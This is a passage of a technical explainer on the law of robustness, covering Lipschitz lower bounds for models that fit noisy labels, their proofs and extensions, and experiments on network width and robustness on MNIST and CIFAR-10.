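Each bump has a height of 1 or −1 at its own training input, falls off with a slope of 2, and reaches zero at a distance of 0.5. If all the training inputs are at least 1 apart, the bumps do not overlap. The function then fits every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

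Random inputs in a high-dimensional space easily meet that condition. On a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, 60,000 random points form 1.8 billion pairs, and even the closest pair is usually about 1.25 apart. The typical distance is about 1.4, or 71% of the diameter, not the full diameter that Quanta Magazine reports for almost all of the points. A smooth fit needs extra parameters because of isoperimetry. The article attributes this need to the separation between points, which actually makes a smooth fit possible.

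Each of the n bumps takes d numbers for its centre and one for its height, so the model has n(d + 1) parameters. In the example, that is 60,000 × 785, or 47.1 million. The law requires L to be at least about 1 for a model of this size, and the bump model has an L of 2.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that models with fewer parameters, down to about n, can also match the bound up to constants and logarithms. One way is to ignore some of the coordinates. Suppose the bumps use only 196 of the 784. Distances between the inputs shrink by about half, so each bump must be half as wide and twice as steep. L rises from 2 to about 4, while the number of parameters falls to 11.8 million. The bound rises from 1 to 2, so L is still within a factor of about 2 of it.

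A neural network can do much the same. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, used one ReLU neuron per training input:

f(x) = Σ 10 yᵢ × max(0, xᵢ · x − 0.9)

Each neuron is active only close to its own input, and the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the sphere. Shmalo reduced this constant to below 5 by using two neurons per input. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about n/d neurons, or 77 in the running example, compared with 60,000 for the smooth fit. Bubeck and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random data of increasing dimension d. The steepest slope they measured stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons.

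The bump model is useless as a classifier because it outputs zero on almost every new input. A better model would combine a good robust classifier with small corrections around the mislabelled training inputs. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved that fitting noisy labels need not make a classifier vulnerable in high dimensions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, some classifier fits every noisy label and still resists nearly all changes smaller than a quarter of the radius. This works because the training inputs are far apart, so the corrections affect only a tiny share of new inputs.

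The argument fails once there are so many training inputs that almost every input lies close to a mislabelled one. Paleka and Sanyal proved that every classifier that fits the noise is then vulnerable, whatever its size. But their theorem would need on the order of 10^784 examples if the data filled the whole space of MNIST-sized images and an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2.

### Why distillation does not help

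Distillation means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. It might seem to offer a way around the law, because one could train a 47-million-parameter teacher to fit the data smoothly and then distil it into a student with 600,000 parameters.

This cannot work if the student has to both fit the noisy labels and stay smooth. The union bound covers every function the student's parameters can express, including those it could find only with a teacher's help. If the student fits all of the coin-flip labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least about 9. If its Lipschitz constant is about 1, its training error can fall below the noise level by only about √(600,000 / 47 million), or 0.11. That leaves an error of at least about 0.89, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

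The student can still be smooth if it learns the predictable part of the labels and ignores the noise. Its training error is then near σ², and the law puts no limit on its smoothness. Distillation could therefore produce a small robust model, but not one that has also memorised the noisy labels.

Other kinds of compression face the same limit. In the version of the law that von Berg and colleagues proved for classifiers, the logarithm of the number of available functions replaces p. A model stored in b bits is one of at most 2^b models, so the number of bits limits how much noise it can fit smoothly. Rounding the weights to fewer bits lowers that limit because it reduces the number of possible models.

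Pruning, which removes most of a network's weights after training, adds some freedom because the developer can choose which weights to keep. Choosing 600,000 weights out of 47 million adds about 8 bits per remaining weight, which changes the logarithmic factor but not the dependence on n and d. The argument requires the developer to fix the file format before seeing the data. Otherwise, the developer could hide the training labels in the program that reads the file.

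### What depth changes

The number of layers affects the formula only through the logarithm. The proof rounds each parameter finely enough that the output hardly changes. In a deep network, a rounding error in an early layer can grow in every later one. If each layer can multiply an error by 10, an error in the first of 20 layers can be 10^19 times larger at the output. Weights in the first layer then need about 19 more decimal digits than weights in the last layer.

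The number of digits grows in proportion to the number of layers, D, so the model acts like a list of about exp(Dp) functions. The bound becomes

L ≥ (ε/σ) × √( nd / (Dp) )

For a network with 20 layers, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 4.5, from 9 to about 2 with 600,000 parameters and coin-flip labels. The counting argument then no longer rules out a fit this smooth, but a deep network may still be unable to achieve one.

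Depth helps when a network only has to fit the labels. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) cites a proof by Vardi and co-authors that ReLU networks can memorise N distinct points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For 60,000 points, that is about 245 parameters. But 60,000 coin-flip labels contain 60,000 bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 245 bits, far more than the 16 or 32 common in practice.

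The theorem requires bounded parameters because a single number with unlimited digits could encode the whole training set, and the number of parameters would then not indicate how many functions a model can represent. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law, while Shmalo proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks whatever the size of their weights.

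### Why the law needs noise

If the labels contain no noise, σ² is zero. Squared error cannot be negative, so no model can fit below the noise level, and the theorem does not apply.

The bound needs the assumption of noisy labels because it can fail without it. Suppose that each label is the projection of its input onto some fixed direction. A linear function with 784 parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1 then fits any number of examples exactly. For 60,000 such examples, the formula without its noise factor would wrongly require an L of at least √60,000, or about 245. A smooth function can fit these labels because they vary smoothly with the inputs, so it does not need to match any of them by luck.

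A related version of the law covers some training data that is hard to fit for reasons other than noise. Von Berg and colleagues replace the noise level with the lowest error rate that any classifier in the model class achieves on new data. That rate can be positive even when every label is correct, because the model class may be unable to represent the true rule. If every classifier in the class mislabels at least 10% of new inputs, but one mislabels only 2% of the training inputs, that one must have memorised some examples, and the same kind of counting argument applies. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, new inputs lie close to that classifier's decision boundary on average, unless the class has on the order of nd parameters.

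## Under which conditions has the law been proved?

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law of robustness for models with bounded parameters, isoperimetric inputs and squared error. Later papers relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The law still holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, and for the losses developers use to train classifiers. It becomes much weaker when the inputs do not satisfy isoperimetry, a property nobody has established for photographs.

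### Weights of any size

The bump model shows why the size of the parameters matters. For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, it uses 47.1 million numbers. Writing each to six digits and joining them end to end gives a single number of about 283 million digits. A program that computes the bump function from this number has one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of 2, but the law would require a constant of at least about 6,900 for a one-parameter model.

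The law can fail even for three-layer neural networks, which are less flexible than arbitrary programs. Bubeck and Sellke constructed such networks with huge weights that fit noisy data far more smoothly than the law allows for their number of parameters.

The law began as a conjecture about two layers. In 2020, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

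c × √(n/m)

for some constant c, whatever the size of its weights. Each neuron has about d parameters, so this is the same as √(nd/p). The conjecture covers every Lipschitz activation function, the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved it when n is close to d, and for polynomial activations of degree q when n is close to d^q. They also proved a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound calculated from the weights.

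In July 2026 Shmalo proved the conjecture for ReLU, and for every other continuous activation made of straight pieces, up to one logarithm. With high probability, every such network that fits the labels to ε below the noise level satisfies

L ≥ c × ε × √( n / (m log(C m n d / ε)) )

where c and C are constants that depend only on the activation.

The proof limits how sharply each neuron can bend the network's output. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in the input space and rises at a steady rate on the other, so it puts a kink in the network's output along that boundary. Most points on the boundary lie away from the boundaries of all the other neurons. Near such a point, the combined output of the other neurons is linear, so it cannot cancel the kink. If the network's slope always lies between −L and L, the slope can change by at most 2L at the kink.

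Suppose one neuron in a two-layer network has a kink of 10,000 and another has a kink of −10,000. If their boundaries coincide, the kinks cancel and the pair adds at most a straight slope. If the boundaries are even slightly apart, the slope between them differs by 10,000 from the slope on either side, so the network's Lipschitz constant L must be at least 5,000. Huge weights therefore either cancel out or make the function steep. Every two-layer network with Lipschitz constant L can be rewritten with kinks of at most 2L, and the counting argument then works as it does for bounded parameters. The argument fails with a third layer, because a later neuron can switch off in the region around an earlier kink and hide it.

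The result depends on the number of distinct kinks in the output, so duplicate neurons do not lower the bound. It also applies to a network with a single convolutional layer, whose neurons share weights.

Shmalo's bound on the weights does not carry over to smooth activations, which have no kinks, because huge weights can then produce a smooth function. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, biases that differ by a millionth, and output weights of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000. With ReLU, their sum climbs from 0 to 1 over a millionth. With a smooth activation, the sum is close to the activation's derivative, which can change slowly everywhere.

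For general activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture mainly for very narrow networks. A network with one neuron and an added linear term depends on only two numbers computed from the input. When 60,000 points are mapped to two dimensions, many pairs with opposite labels are only about 1/√60,000 apart, so L must be of the order of √60,000, or about 245. Each extra neuron adds a dimension and weakens this argument. A sharper version covers two or three neurons over a wide range of dimensions, but the conjecture remains open for most wider networks, and it is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary.

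Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty on steep slopes. With 24, 96 and 384 neurons, the steepest measured slopes were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The slopes satisfied the bound but fell much less than it did. It is not known whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons than examples can reach √(n/m).

### Data without isoperimetry

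Isoperimetry makes every smooth function nearly constant on typical inputs, which need not be true for other data. For example, if the inputs lie along a straight line of length 2, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can take every value from −1 to 1.

For arbitrary inputs in a ball of radius 1, Wu and colleagues proved that L must be at least of order ε√(n/p). This bound is very weak. As Peter (2026) notes in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Wu and colleagues also proved that fitting random labels takes about n parameters, even if the model need not be smooth. With that many parameters, √(n/p) is about 1, so the bound does not rule out robust models. For 60,000 random labels, the constants in the proof make the bound exceed 1 only for models with fewer than 60 parameters, which are too few to fit the labels.

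Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit to general data, but a weak lower bound does not show that such a fit exists. They also present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. However, the conjecture divides n by the number of neurons, while their bound divides it by the number of parameters, which makes their bound weaker by a factor of √d.

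Their second bound does not involve the number of parameters:

L ≥ order of ε × n^(1/d)

The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L follows from comparing the training error with the error on new data. No function has an expected error below σ² on new data, so a model with a training error of σ² − ε has an error at least ε higher on new data. A smooth function can differ this much only if new inputs tend to lie far from the training inputs. In d dimensions, n training inputs can fill the ball so that new inputs lie about n^(−1/d) from the nearest one, and over that distance the function changes by at most about L × n^(−1/d). L must therefore be at least about ε × n^(1/d). This bound holds for models of any size and for any norm, whereas Bubeck and Sellke stated their law for the ℓ2 norm.

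The table compares the bounds for 60,000 coin-flip labels and an exact fit, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound on L | 60,000 parameters | 600,000 parameters | 47 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p), isoperimetric data, d = 784 | 28 | 9 | 1 |
| √(nd/p), isoperimetric data, d = 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| √(n/p), any bounded data | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| n^(1/d), any bounded data, d = 784 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
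| n^(1/d), any bounded data, d = 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In 784 dimensions, the n^(1/d) bound hardly matters, since raising it to 2 would take 2^784 (about 10^236) examples. In ten dimensions the bound is 3, and √(nd/p) falls below that once a model has about 67,000 parameters. Adding more parameters then cannot lower the required Lipschitz constant any further.

Wu and colleagues conclude that more data can hurt robustness and suggest using fewer examples or adding coordinates that spread the inputs out. This advice applies only to models that memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention a simpler way to avoid the law, which is to stop training once the error reaches the noise level.

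### Log-concave data

Peter's own theorem covers an intermediate case, log-concave distributions, which are those whose density has a concave logarithm. These include Gaussians and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under isoperimetry, the probability that a smooth function's value is k typical deviations from its average falls roughly like exp(−k²/2). For log-concave data, the guarantee is only about exp(−k). For k = 10, these probabilities are about 2 in 10^22 and 5 in 100,000.

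Peter proved that the bound of order √(nd/p) survives these heavier tails if the model is small enough. The condition is

p × log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ) ≤ 61n

where W is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, J is how fast the output can change with the parameters, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the first logarithm is about 20, the condition allows roughly three parameters per example, or 180,000 in the running example. For log-concave data the bound is also lower by a factor of order √(log d), although Peter notes that a proof of the KLS conjecture in convex geometry, announced in 2026, removes this loss.

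A smooth fit probably needs far more than three parameters per example, and Peter's bound is weaker for such models. It is of order n√d/p, up to logarithms, the form Bubeck and Sellke had said they could prove for such data. A Lipschitz constant near 1 then requires only about n√d parameters instead of nd, which is 28 times fewer in 784 dimensions. Peter showed that the weaker bound is the best possible for some Laplace data, but only when the left side of the condition exceeds 2^28 × n, or about 268 million per example. At realistic sizes, the theorem does not determine whether a smooth fit to log-concave data needs n√d parameters, nd, or something in between.

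### From squared error to classification

Squared error suits models that predict a number. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Das, Batra and Srivastava extended the law to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes both. Each one measures how far a convex function φ lies above its tangent:

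φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f)

With φ(t) = t², this is the squared error (y − f)². For every loss in the family, the best possible prediction is the average label for the input, so each loss has its own noise level. Under cross-entropy, the noise level for coin-flip labels is log 2, or 0.69, which is the loss of a model that always predicts 50%. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the noise level is 0.33. A model whose training loss is clearly below the noise level must have memorised some of the noise.

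This version of the law still concerns the Lipschitz constant of the model's score, which may be steep only in places far from any real input. von Berg and colleagues instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Suppose that a classifier's training error is lower, by ε, than the error of every classifier in its class on new data. Under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, its class stability is then at most of order

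(1/ε) × √(p/(nd))

when p is at least n. With about n parameters and a fixed ε, this is of order 1/√d, or 3.6% of the input's length in 784 dimensions. The result also applies to classifiers whose scores jump, such as networks that round their internal values.

The theorem assumes a finite list of classifiers. Extending it to continuous parameters is harder because a tiny change in a parameter can flip every label. For example, the scores 0.001 × tanh(x) and −0.001 × tanh(x) are almost equal, but their signs are opposite for every x except 0. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds the class stability.

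More parameters do not always allow greater stability. If a classifier splits a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions evenly between two labels, isoperimetry implies that nearly every input is within 0.1 of an input with the other label, however large the model is. The same effect explains why no classifier can be robust in the setting of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi's theorem. A classifier can be more stable if it gives almost all inputs the same label, or if the data form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to such clusters, which is the more useful case in practice.

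### Experiments on network width

To test whether larger networks are more stable, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and networks with step-function neurons on MNIST. Every network they compared had reached at least 99% training accuracy. They then attacked each test image with several ℓ2 methods and recorded the smallest change that altered the label, up to a size of 2. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

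On CIFAR-10, the stability of the fully connected networks rose with width and then levelled off, following the same trend as test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. The convolutional and step-function networks also became more stable as they grew. Judging by their layer widths, the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 had about 1 to 36 million parameters, while nd is 154 million if every pixel value counts as a dimension.

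At first, the eight-layer networks on MNIST were less stable the wider they were. Von Berg and colleagues attributed this to training time, since the narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Further training makes a network more confident even after it has classified every training image correctly. When all the networks were trained for seven passes, stability again rose with width.

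These results are consistent with the law but do not test it closely. The law sets only an upper limit on stability, so many patterns would satisfy it. The MNIST result also shows that training time alone can change stability.

Von Berg and colleagues also varied the spread of artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions. As the networks got wider, stability rose and then levelled off when the spread was small, but eventually fell when it was large. They take this as a sign that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry. However, a larger spread only rescales the inputs, and the law holds at every scale, so the change may come from how the networks trained.

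### Error under attack on new inputs

The law relates a model's training error to its Lipschitz constant. Users care more about how often attacks succeed on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship among these three quantities a "fantastic open problem".

More, Das and colleagues (2026) address part of it in *Does Order Matter*. They measure error under attack by the largest squared error that an attacker can cause within an ℓ2 perturbation budget, written ρ here. On the training data, moving an input by ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the error under attack is at most

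(√(training error) + Lρ)²

On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise, even without an attacker. A smooth model that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is. For coin-flip labels, suppose the training error is 0.25, L is 2 and ρ is 0.1. The error under attack is then at most 0.49 on the training data but at least 1 on new data.

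From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. They then consider only models with a limited error under attack on new data, and obtain a bound that depends on ρ. Ignoring constants, it is

L ≥ Δ / ( ρ√(σ² − ε) + n^(−1/d) + ρ√Δ )

where Δ is what remains of ε after subtracting n^(−1/d) and a smaller sampling term. A larger ρ makes the right side smaller, so this bound is never of a higher order than the one Wu and colleagues had already proved for the same models. It also requires Δ to be positive. With 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.99, which leaves almost nothing of ε even for coin-flip labels, and the constants in the proof use up the rest.

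Neither bound involves the number of parameters, and both apply only to squared error. More and colleagues also do not prove that a model with low error on new data under attack must have a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke relied on this still unproved assumption when they compared the law with experiments on MNIST.

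## Does having enough parameters make a model robust?

Having enough parameters does not by itself make a model robust. The law of robustness sets a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Extra parameters lower that limit, but a model's constant can still be above it. With 47 million parameters, the bump model fits 60,000 coin-flip labels with a Lipschitz constant of 2, but another model of the same size could fit them with a constant of 2,000. The fit a developer gets depends on the model's design and on how training selects among the possible fits.

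### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied two simplified neural networks for which an exact formula gives the outcome of training. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights vᵢ:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ φ(vᵢ · x)

Training adjusts only the k output weights θᵢ, so the model has k parameters. A neural tangent kernel model trains the first-layer weights, but replaces the network's output with an approximation that is linear in the changes to those weights. Very wide networks behave much like this approximation when training moves each weight only slightly. Bombari and colleagues studied a version with 2k neurons and 2kd parameters.

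One measure of robustness is the model's sensitivity at a new input z, ‖z‖ × ‖∇f(z)‖, where f(z) is the model's score. If the sensitivity is 10, an attacker who changes the input by 5% of its length can move the score by about 0.5. A robust model's sensitivity stays below some constant as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow.

For random features fitted to noisy labels, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, no matter how many parameters the model has. This bound grows slowly, since doubling it takes 64 times as many examples. The proof bounds the model's slope at a new input by a ratio. The numerator measures how closely the slopes of the features at the new input line up with the features of the training inputs, and the denominator measures the overall size of the training features. Doubling the number of neurons doubles both,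 so the ratio stays the same.

The numerator is large only if the activation function φ has a nonzero mean slope over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh rises everywhere, so its mean slope is positive. An even function such as x² is symmetric about zero, so its mean slope is zero.

For tangent kernel models with an even activation, Bombari and colleagues proved that sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the law's lower bound. These models therefore become robust once they have somewhat more than nd parameters.

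The two theorems cover different activations, so they do not show that the type of model makes the difference. Bombari and colleagues' experiments on Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 fill in the missing cases:

| Model | tanh (mean slope not zero) | x² (even) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Proved: not robust at any size | Observed: sensitivity keeps falling as the model grows |
| Neural tangent kernel | Observed on Gaussian data: sensitivity levels off about ten times higher than for x² | Even activations, proved: robust above about nd parameters |

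The activation therefore seems to matter more than the type of model. Common activations are unfavourable, since ReLU, for example, has a mean slope of 1/2. Switching to an even activation also has a drawback, because both models then give the same score to x and −x, so they would have to label a photograph and its negative alike.

The positive theorem also assumes that the number of neurons is at most proportional to the input dimension d, while robustness requires somewhat more neurons than training examples. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only when the number of examples is at most roughly d. MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, far exceeds that limit.

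### How gradient training can choose a fragile network

Ordinary training changes every layer too much for a linear approximation to capture. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training moves it towards a point that meets the standard conditions for minimising the size of the weights while every example scores at least 1 for its own class. The weights at that point may not be the smallest possible.

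Small weights might be expected to make a network smooth. Vardi and colleagues gave an example in which they do the opposite. Take 784 training inputs of length 28, one along each axis of a 784-dimensional space, and label half of them 1 and half −1. Two networks fit these labels exactly:

- with biases: f(x) = Σ yᵢ × max(0, 2xᵢ · x/784 − 1)
- without biases: f(x) = Σ yᵢ × max(0, xᵢ · x/784)

In the network with biases, each training input activates only its own neuron. The other neurons stay off until the input has moved a distance of 14, so no shorter change can flip the label. The network without biases has weights half as large, so the pressure towards small weights favours it. But each training input lies exactly at the threshold where the other 783 neurons switch on. An attacker can switch on the neurons of the opposite class by adding a small amount of each of its 392 inputs. Each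 of these neurons contributes about −0.005, and together they move the score from 1 to −1. This change has length 2.8, a fifth of what the network with biases can withstand.

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow produces networks vulnerable to small input changes whenever the n training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and both classes are well represented. A single change of length about √(d/n), where d is the input dimension, flips the network's prediction on every training example when added to one class and subtracted from the other. Networks that withstand changes of order √d exist, but gradient flow does not converge to them at any width.

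For random inputs, the proof covers only up to about √d examples. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, one small change still flipped every example whose score was close to the minimum, which was at least 92% of them. Vardi and colleagues also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many examples as dimensions, and the size of the harmful change stayed almost the same. The law of robustness applies to these experiments because the labels were uniformly random and the inputs lay on a sphere. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the law requires about a million parameters for robustness. The network with 8,000 neurons has eight million parameters, but it was no more robust against this attack than the one with 100,000 parameters.

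*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs and to much larger training sets. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and every input in a cluster has the same label. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the network's answer on nearly all of them. With 25 clusters, that is about a fifth of what a robust network could withstand, ignoring constants. The labels contain no noise, so the law of robustness does not apply, and the network is fragile for another reason.

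Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input is both accurate and robust. That method is fast, so computational hardness does not explain the vulnerability either. The task belongs in World 5, where a good algorithm exists, and gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network is the wrong algorithm for it. The attacker needs to know only the cluster centres and their labels, because the same change to an input works against every network that gradient flow might reach.

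These theorems describe where training ends up after unlimited time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a similar result for a finite number of steps and showed that each neuron's weights approach the average of all the cluster centres in one class. An input from any single cluster aligns only weakly with that average, so a short step in the direction opposite to the average is enough to outweigh the alignment.

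Li and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no additional parameters. If each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of only its class, gradient descent learns each centre separately, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image model, networks trained on all ten classes resisted attacks on a two-class task better than those trained on only the two classes. The theorem requires d to be at least of order k^10, or ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, but a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions behaved the same way.

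Changing the activation function can also make a model more robust. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that with a polynomial version of ReLU, neurons tend to learn the individual cluster centres, and the network can withstand any attack up to a fixed radius.

All of these proofs concern two-layer networks, idealised data and training without an attacker, and they show that extra width is not guaranteed to help. It may well help on real images, since wider networks were generally more stable on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in experiments by von Berg and colleagues.

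### Is the Lipschitz constant the right measure?

The law of robustness limits the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. When asked on Twitter in June 2021 whether this was the correct notion of adversarial robustness, Bubeck (2021) said it was not, but called it "a natural and tractable mathematical proxy".

A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that real inputs are at risk. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) gives the example of a function that is constant except in a tiny, extremely steep region. Most language models are transformers, which use self-attention to combine different parts of their input. Von Berg and colleagues note that self-attention is in general not Lipschitz. A model with no finite Lipschitz constant satisfies the law's lower bound at any size, so the law gives no information about its robustness.

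An alternative measure is the slope averaged over the data. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law fails for this measure, because a model can fit noisy labels with an average squared slope that is exponentially small in the dimension. The bump model is an example, since it is flat at almost every new input. Using only 196 of the 784 coordinates doubles its Lipschitz constant but leaves its average slope practically zero.

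However, the smaller model is easier to attack, because an attacker has to move an input only half as far to reach a bump. The average slope doesn't reflect this because it depends on the function only at each input, not nearby. Von Berg and colleagues' class stability, the average distance to the nearest change of label, does reflect it, and there is a version of the law for class stability. The law's failure for average slopes therefore seems to be more a problem with average slope as a measure than with the law.

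In some standard models, memorising noise increases even the average slope. Dohmatob measured this as the square root of the average squared slope, for inputs of length 1. In infinitely wide random-feature and tangent kernel models, it is at least of order √n when the model memorises a fixed share of the noise in n examples and the input dimension d exceeds n. The result covers ReLU activations, and it means that even infinitely many neurons do not make these models smooth. It is compatible with Bombari and colleagues' robust tangent kernel models, which have even activations and limited width.

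The Barron norm, another measure of smoothness, roughly adds up the sizes of the weights in a two-layer network. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof that a network can be close to the smallest that fits the data and still have a nearly optimal Barron norm, so there is no trade-off between this norm and size. However, a nearly optimal Barron norm does not make the small network robust, because its Lipschitz constant must still satisfy the law of robustness.

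### What happens to the Lipschitz constant as networks widen

Researchers estimate the Lipschitz constant of a large network by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants to get an upper bound and using the steepest slope they find at a sample of inputs as a lower bound.

Two studies found that estimates of a network's Lipschitz constant follow a pattern known as double descent. As the network grows, the estimate peaks near the size at which the network can just fit all the training data, and then falls. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) plots this for fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks, including some trained on MNIST with 10% of the labels shuffled. For the vision transformers, the lower bound also includes slopes at a million blends of CIFAR-10 images. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double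 Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern for an upper bound on the constant of piecewise-linear networks.

The fall in the Lipschitz constant after the peak is consistent with the law describing real networks. Networks to the left of the peak are too small to fit all the data, so they may not fit it below the noise level, in which case the law does not apply to them. But the law sets only a minimum for the constant, so it does not predict the fall. The fall also depends on training, which evidently finds smoother fits in these larger networks.

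### Stopping before the network memorises noise

The law applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level, so a developer who stops training at that level does not need a large model. Bubeck and Sellke cite 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation that stopping early works. Those experiments concern robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training keeps reducing error under attack on the training data but increases it on new data.

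Memorising noise creates a gap between a model's error under attack on new data and on the training data. The table gives the smallest possible size of this gap. It extends the earlier example from More and colleagues, with coin-flip labels, a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Training error without an attack | Guaranteed gap under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 |
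| 0 | 0.96 |

The gap between training error and error on new data widens as the model memorises more noise. The calculation does not fully explain robust overfitting, in which the error on new data rises, because the gap could widen through a fall in training error alone.

The theorem of Paleka and Sanyal on wrong labels offers a possible reason. Let N be the number of balls, each with half the attacker's budget as its radius, needed to cover the data, and let η be the share of wrong labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can fool every classifier that fits all the labels on at least a quarter of new inputs, provided that the number of examples is at least

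(8N/η) × log(2N/δ)

If 1,000 balls cover the data and 10% of the labels are wrong, the theorem applies with 99% confidence given about a million examples. If 1% are wrong, it takes about ten million. MNIST has far too few images for the theorem to apply if the data fill the whole space, yet Paleka and Sanyal report that neural networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images lose robustness when they memorise wrong labels. They conclude that the kind of classifier training produces must be part of the cause.

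Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a two-dimensional plane. One classifier surrounds each wrong label with a tiny interval, which puts few other inputs at risk. Another surrounds it with a T-shaped region, which is narrow on the line but spreads out just above it. An attacker can push many correctly classified inputs slightly off the line and into the head of the T. For classifiers of this shape, on the order of 1/η examples are enough to put a constant share of inputs at risk. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that neural networks behave similarly, because they vary more smoothly away from the data than along it.

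Stopping training early would prevent this kind of damage. Developers usually stop when accuracy on unaltered validation data starts to fall, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that this signal can be missing in large networks. They trained networks on 5,600 pictures of cats and dogs, together with 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Smaller or shallower networks became worse at telling new cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after they had memorised every car, and lost little afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not test the networks against attacks. But if memorisation also makes such networks fragile, a developer who watches only ordinary accuracy would see no reason to stop. Measuring robust accuracy on separate validation data would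 be safer.

Early stopping also cannot fix fragility that isn't caused by noise. Every label is correct in Li and colleagues' clusters, yet their theorem shows that the network is already fragile after on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. At that point it classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Stopping sooner probably would not help in that case, although finer labels did.

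## What model sizes did the law predict, and what happened with image models?

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke used the law of robustness to estimate that a robust image model would need 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. The MNIST figure roughly matches older experiments, although the estimate is loose enough to match many results. Nobody appears to have tested the ImageNet figure, since the largest published ImageNet model trained against attacks has about 1 billion parameters. Models far smaller than the estimate have still become much more robust since 2021, and larger data sets and better training seem to have contributed more than size did.

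### The estimate for MNIST

The law allows a Lipschitz constant near 1 only if a model has about n × d parameters, where n is the number of training images and d is the dimension of the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Its dimension is harder to determine because the 784 pixels in each image do not vary independently. The corners are almost always black, and neighbouring pixels in a stroke change together. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary.

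"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" cites two studies that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10, and it allows a range from 15 to 150. Multiplying by the 60,000 training images gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. The law has been proven with effective dimension in place of pixel count for data on a surface that curves enough like a sphere, but nobody has shown that digits or photographs lie on such a surface.

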